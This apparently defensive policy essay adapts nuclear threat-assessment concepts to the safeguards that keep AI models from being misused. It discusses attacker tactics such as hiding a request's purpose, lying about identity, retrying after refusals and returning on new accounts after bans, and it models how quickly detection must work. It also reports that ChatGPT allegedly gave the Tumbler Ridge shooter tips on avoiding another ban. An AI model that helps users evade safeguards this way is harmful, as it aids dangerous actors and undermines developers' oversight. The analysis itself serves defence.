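If a model has strong safeguards, the most dangerous thing an actor could buy may be a specialist's help. A novice with $50,000 could pay for skills that no amount of computing would supply, and would still count as a novice in the developer's profile. Hiring is risky for the actor, since the specialist may recognise the purpose and go to the police.

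### Stealth, deception and force

The IAEA asks officials to consider tactics such as stealth, deception, force, reconnaissance and social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping. The first three have rough counterparts in the misuse of AI:

| Nuclear tactic | AI counterpart | Safeguards it mainly tests | Where signs may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Hiding the purpose of a request | Refusals and filters | The pattern across many requests |
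| Deception | Lying about identity or employer | Vetting and identity checks | Account and payment records |
| Force | Repeated attempts | Refusals, filters and bans | The number of blocked requests |

The last column matters because a developer can detect only what it records. Li and colleagues write that at nuclear plants, ordinary network data can reveal a hacker who knows only standard computer systems, but detecting one who understands the plant may require data on temperatures and pressures. Similarly, a developer that counts blocked requests might catch repeated attempts but miss a user who gives a false employer.

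As in a nuclear attack scenario, an attacker's tactics also affect both halves of the timing model, the time needed to get the help and the time until detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated attempts would get the help in 2 weeks but lead to detection after 1, while careful concealment would take 8 weeks and delay detection until week 20. The safeguards would stop anyone who relies on repeated attempts. They would also stop a stealthy attacker who gives up after 4 weeks, but not one who can spend 39. Stealth and patience therefore belong together in a profile, and a stealthy but hurried attacker may not be worth planning for.

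Some nuclear threat descriptions grade stealth directly. Li and colleagues reproduce a matrix from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It sorts cyber attackers into eight levels by attributes including intensity, stealth, time and number of people. Attackers at the lowest level have low stealth and days or weeks available, while those at the highest have high stealth and years or decades. An AI developer could use these grades without publishing any method of attack.

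### Should a profile list tactics?

A fixed list of tactics lets testers repeat the same tests on each new model and compare the results to see whether a filter has become weaker. An instruction to resist "any realistic attack" does not give them a consistent set of tests to compare.

The disadvantage is that a developer may prepare only for what is listed. The IAEA warns that a security system designed only for known threats might fail against future ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly advises developers to keep updating their threat models, because malicious actors continually try new techniques.

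Suppose 80% of attempts use listed tactics and safeguards stop 99% of them, while the other 20% use unlisted tactics and safeguards stop half of them. Then 10.8% of all attempts succeed (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%), and more than nine tenths of those successes use unlisted tactics. Stopping 99.9% of the listed attempts instead of 99% would reduce the total only to about 10.1%. Attackers can also learn which tactics fail, so the share of attempts using unlisted tactics would probably grow.

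Meta says its approach considers realistic scenarios "rather than a fixed enumeration of attack techniques". It assumes competent adversaries whose abilities depend on how Meta releases the model. They use the best available methods of getting answers through the normal interface, and if the model is open-weight, they can also retrain it.

Yet Meta's example of an acceptable result relies on something close to a list of attacks. In a biological weapons test, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against "a typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta presents these figures as an illustration and may raise them for riskier models.

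The 40% figure also shows why a tactic such as repeated attempts needs its own test. If each attempt at a question had an independent 40% chance of a refusal or safe answer, the chance of getting only refusals or safe answers in five attempts would be about 1% (0.4^5). Real attempts are not independent, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Still, a per-attempt pass mark means little until the developer decides how many attempts to expect from an attacker and whether anything will stop them.

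The US nuclear rule lists broad tactics and leaves operators and their regulator to work out the specific attacks, which seems a reasonable compromise. An AI developer could likewise require tests of hidden purposes, false identities and repeated attempts, then give red teams a budget and time to find unlisted methods. The broad list would guarantee minimum coverage, and the open-ended testing would show how much the list missed.

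New tactics will still appear between reviews. The IAEA recommends a process for sharing urgent threat information with operators, and suggests that governments agree in advance on higher threat levels and the extra measures each one requires. A developer could similarly prepare stricter filter settings and switch them on when someone publishes a serious jailbreak, so that honest users would face more blocked requests for a few days instead of all year.

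### What testers should state about the attacker

The UK AI Security Institute divides safeguards against misuse into three groups. System safeguards stop people who have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep malicious people away from the model, and maintenance safeguards ensure that protection lasts. An attacker who hides their purpose mainly tests the system safeguards, while one who lies about their employer tests the access safeguards. A claim about the safeguards as a whole could hide a weakness in one group.

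The institute encourages developers to name the threat actors they have in mind but lets them choose which attributes to describe, so naming "a novice" would arguably be enough to follow its advice.

NIST's draft guide names more of them. It attributes misuse risk partly to malicious actors' "motivations, resources, and constraints", and lists time, infrastructure and niche expertise among the things testers may be unable to simulate. The Frontier Model Forum, which has no official authority, is the most explicit about equipment. It wants developers to write scenarios that describe the actor, the techniques, each stage of the attack, and the tools, skills and resources the attack requires.

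A developer could specify all of these attributes in a sentence or two. For example, it might require its safeguards to stop one person who has a biology degree, $1,000, the best open-weight model and 4 weeks, and who may hide their purpose and try again after a refusal. A red team could test whether the safeguards meet that requirement, and a critic could object that $1,000 is too low.

The UK AI Security Institute also recommends reassessing safeguards regularly, because those that were good enough at release may not stay that way. Assumptions about equipment probably go out of date fastest. The person who needs 10 weeks this year may need only 3 next year, without learning anything new, if someone releases a better open-weight model.

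## Motivation and willingness to be caught

Better equipment helps a person finish sooner, but it doesn't determine whether they carry on after the developer bans them or calls the police. That depends mostly on what they are prepared to lose. People often call this "motivation", a word that also covers two other attributes. The IAEA keeps all three apart:

| Attribute | What it describes | IAEA examples | Use in nuclear planning |
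|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Why the actor wants to attack | Money, politics, ideology, a grievance, coercion | Screening adversaries |
| Intent | What the actor wants to happen | Theft, sabotage, embarrassing the operator or the state | Screening, then the goal of the attack |
| Dedication | What the actor will risk | Aversion to risk, willingness to risk their own life | Willingness to kill and to die |

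People with the same motive can differ in dedication. Of two people who hate the same government, one might be willing to go to prison for the cause while the other wouldn't risk a fine. Wanting to do great harm doesn't imply dedication either. For example, whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 did so anonymously.

Dedication also differs from persistence. A fraudster may keep trying for a year under false names but stop as soon as the police start investigating. An attacker who is willing to die may plan only one attempt.

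### Screening by motive

Before officials drop a capable adversary that seems to have no reason to attack, the IAEA wants them to consider whether the adversary's apparent motive is consistent with the consequences of an attack, and whether the evidence about motive and intention is good enough to rely on.

An AI developer could use the same checks before leaving extortionists out of its profile for biological weapons on the grounds that nobody makes money from a pandemic. The motive fits badly with releasing a virus, which might kill the extortionist too, but it fits well with threatening to release one, so the exclusion looks doubtful. The evidence is also likely to be poor, because a developer mostly has to infer motives from prompts, and people can lie in them.

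Once a developer has decided which actors to include in its misuse profiles, their motive has little direct effect on its filters. Their intent matters a little more because it determines which subjects the filters must cover.

### Does deterrence work on everyone?

The US nuclear rule in the Code of Federal Regulations assumes attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", so a plant can't count on frightening them away. A similar argument applies to AI safeguards:

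1. Bans, identity checks and police referrals work partly by deterrence.
2. Deterrence doesn't work on somebody who doesn't mind being identified.
3. Against that person, a safeguard therefore counts only if it blocks the help or leads to someone physically stopping them in time.

The first premise is truer of some safeguards than others. Losing an account is hardly a punishment, so a ban works mainly by cutting off access, which also stops people who don't fear being caught until they open another account. Identity checks deter people who want to stay anonymous, but someone with a clean record who is willing to give their real name will pass. The threat of a police referral is the clearest deterrent of the three.

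Suppose the risk of arrest deters 90% of the people who want help with a weapon and care about being arrested, and other safeguards stop 80% of the rest (both numbers are invented). Then 2% of this group succeed (10% × 20%). Among people who don't care about arrest, the risk deters no one, so 20% succeed. If one in ten would-be attackers doesn't care about arrest, that tenth accounts for just over half of all successes.

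Red teams have permission to attack, so they don't fear arrest. Their results are therefore a better guide to how safeguards perform against an actor who is willing to be caught than against one who is afraid of it. A developer that claims that deterrence adds protection needs other evidence for that claim.

The second premise needs a qualification about timing. Someone who expects to die in an attack may not care who identifies them afterwards, but they probably care a great deal about being stopped beforehand. They may therefore hide their purpose, which slows them down, or avoid the service altogether. Early detection can still deter them, but only if they believe it would lead to someone stopping them, so a ban they can get around in an afternoon wouldn't deter them.

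Identifying a person lets the police intervene, whether or not that person fears them. This is the best reply to the argument, and it is correct, but the conclusion allows for it. Police may also have more time than the developer does. If someone gets the help they want in week 10 and needs another 20 weeks to build a weapon, an arrest in week 25 still prevents the attack. A cyberattack might leave the police only a few days. In either case, the developer first has to decide to tell the police.

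### When developers call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles cases involving violence. After automated flagging and human review, staff escalate a small number of cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, method or time. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may try to stop them from opening new ones.

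The word "imminent" suits a threatened shooting better than a long weapons project. A person six weeks into a 30-week plan may be extremely dangerous without being an imminent danger. OpenAI's 2025 rule for biological misuse does not require the danger to be imminent, but it is a weaker commitment, since the company "may" notify the police "in egregious cases".

Since September 2026, a broader test in Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). When a government asks for data, Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that may involve imminent physical harm or death. These rules permit Anthropic to report someone but don't establish when it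 will. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports to the police within six weeks, with no published threshold for either.

One of Anthropic's reports to police led to an arrest within days. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the police, deputies detained her at home, and court records list a felony charge on 30 September. Constantin reports that she later said she used AI like a "diary", so she may never have meant to carry out the threat. A referral can work quickly when someone makes an open threat, but a person who disguises a weapons project as coursework would be much harder to spot.

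OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases.

In one of them, a Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Counting back from the release puts the arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't have been one of the 200, but it shows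 that a report can lead to an arrest in another country.

### The banned user in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote Canadian town, before killing herself, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025.

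O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered referring it to the police but only banned it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened it, but presents it as one that OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed.

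OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. She also promises better detection of repeat offenders and direct contacts with the Canadian police. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Mother Jones published what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT but didn't disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026). The chatbot reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026).

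A shooting requires much less technical help than a biological weapon, so this case is weak evidence about uplift. People also know about it because it ended terribly, while bans that end the matter don't make the news. But it shows that a developer can detect a dangerous person, ban them, and still miss their other account. A referral could have given the police about eight months to act, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

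### Six weeks and then four

In the base case, someone willing to spend 39 weeks failed only because monitoring found them after 6 of the 10 weeks they needed, and the developer then kept them out. Suppose instead that this person doesn't mind being identified and opens a new account after the ban. They saved their answers, so they need only 4 more weeks and finish before monitoring finds them again, which takes another 6.

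| What happens after the first ban | Progress reached | Do the safeguards hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The person stops | 6 weeks | Yes |
| They return and keep their progress | 10 weeks, before the second ban | No |
| They return but have to start again each time | Never more than 6 weeks | Yes |
| They return, but the police arrest them two weeks later | 8 weeks | Yes |

Returning after a ban takes persistence, but hardly any dedication if the only penalty is another ban. If the developer also reports banned users to the police, only people who are willing to risk arrest, or think they can avoid it, will return.

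Finding the second account faster helps less than one might expect. Suppose the person needs a week to set up each new account, and the developer finds each one after *x* weeks of use. The remaining 4 weeks of work then require 4/*x* new accounts, and the whole attempt takes

6 + 4 + 4/*x* weeks.

If *x* is 1, the person finishes after 14 weeks. To push the total past 39 weeks, the developer would have to find every new account within about a day. Recognising a returning user at sign-up would be better, because the new account would then yield nothing. An identity check could do this even if the person gives their real name, as long as the developer compares that name with its list of banned users.

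*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a milder measure for violent conversations. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. That might help someone who is angry or in distress calm down, but it would delay the person in the base case only slightly, and they have 29 weeks to spare.

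### Actors who want a profit

Someone who misuses a model for money has a reason to stop when it becomes too expensive. They should go ahead only if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt + chance of arrest × cost of arrest.

Suppose an extortionist has a 30% chance of making $100,000. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, the attempt is worth up to $30,000 to them. If safeguards raise its cost from $5,000 to $35,000, a rational extortionist gives up, even though the safeguards are still beatable. An ideological attacker with $50,000 in savings might pay the $35,000 without hesitation, because they aren't expecting to get it back. (All these numbers are invented.)

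A developer can therefore compare what its red team spent on breaking a filter with the extortionist's expected profit and with everything the ideological attacker can raise. If the ideological attacker also doesn't mind prison, the last term of the formula is close to zero, and a greater chance of arrest matters only if the arrest comes in time to stop the attack.

Motive can then help predict which safeguards will be sufficient. Fraud mostly attracts people who want money, so a developer might reasonably rely on bans, identity checks and other measures that make fraud more expensive. Few people would expect to profit from a pandemic, so those who want help causing one are more likely to have motives that added expense alone won't overcome. Against them, the developer needs filters that withhold the help and referrals that reach the police early enough to stop them.

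There is little public evidence on how readily profit-seekers give up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that sounded less obviously non-native. It also refers to a network OpenAI reported in 2025 that ran "pig butchering" scams, in which scammers win victims' trust before taking their money. Scammers evidently still find the model worth using, but this doesn't show how much safeguards hinder them or how much hindrance would make them stop. Those who do stop may move to an open-weight model, so safeguards that protect the developer's service may not protect the victims.

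Motive is also an unreliable guide to dedication. A criminal group might continue an unprofitable attack because a government is paying it. An ideological group might avoid arrest so that it can attack again, and a person acting under coercion might welcome the police. A developer should therefore record what it assumes the actor will risk, even if it has already recorded the actor's motive.
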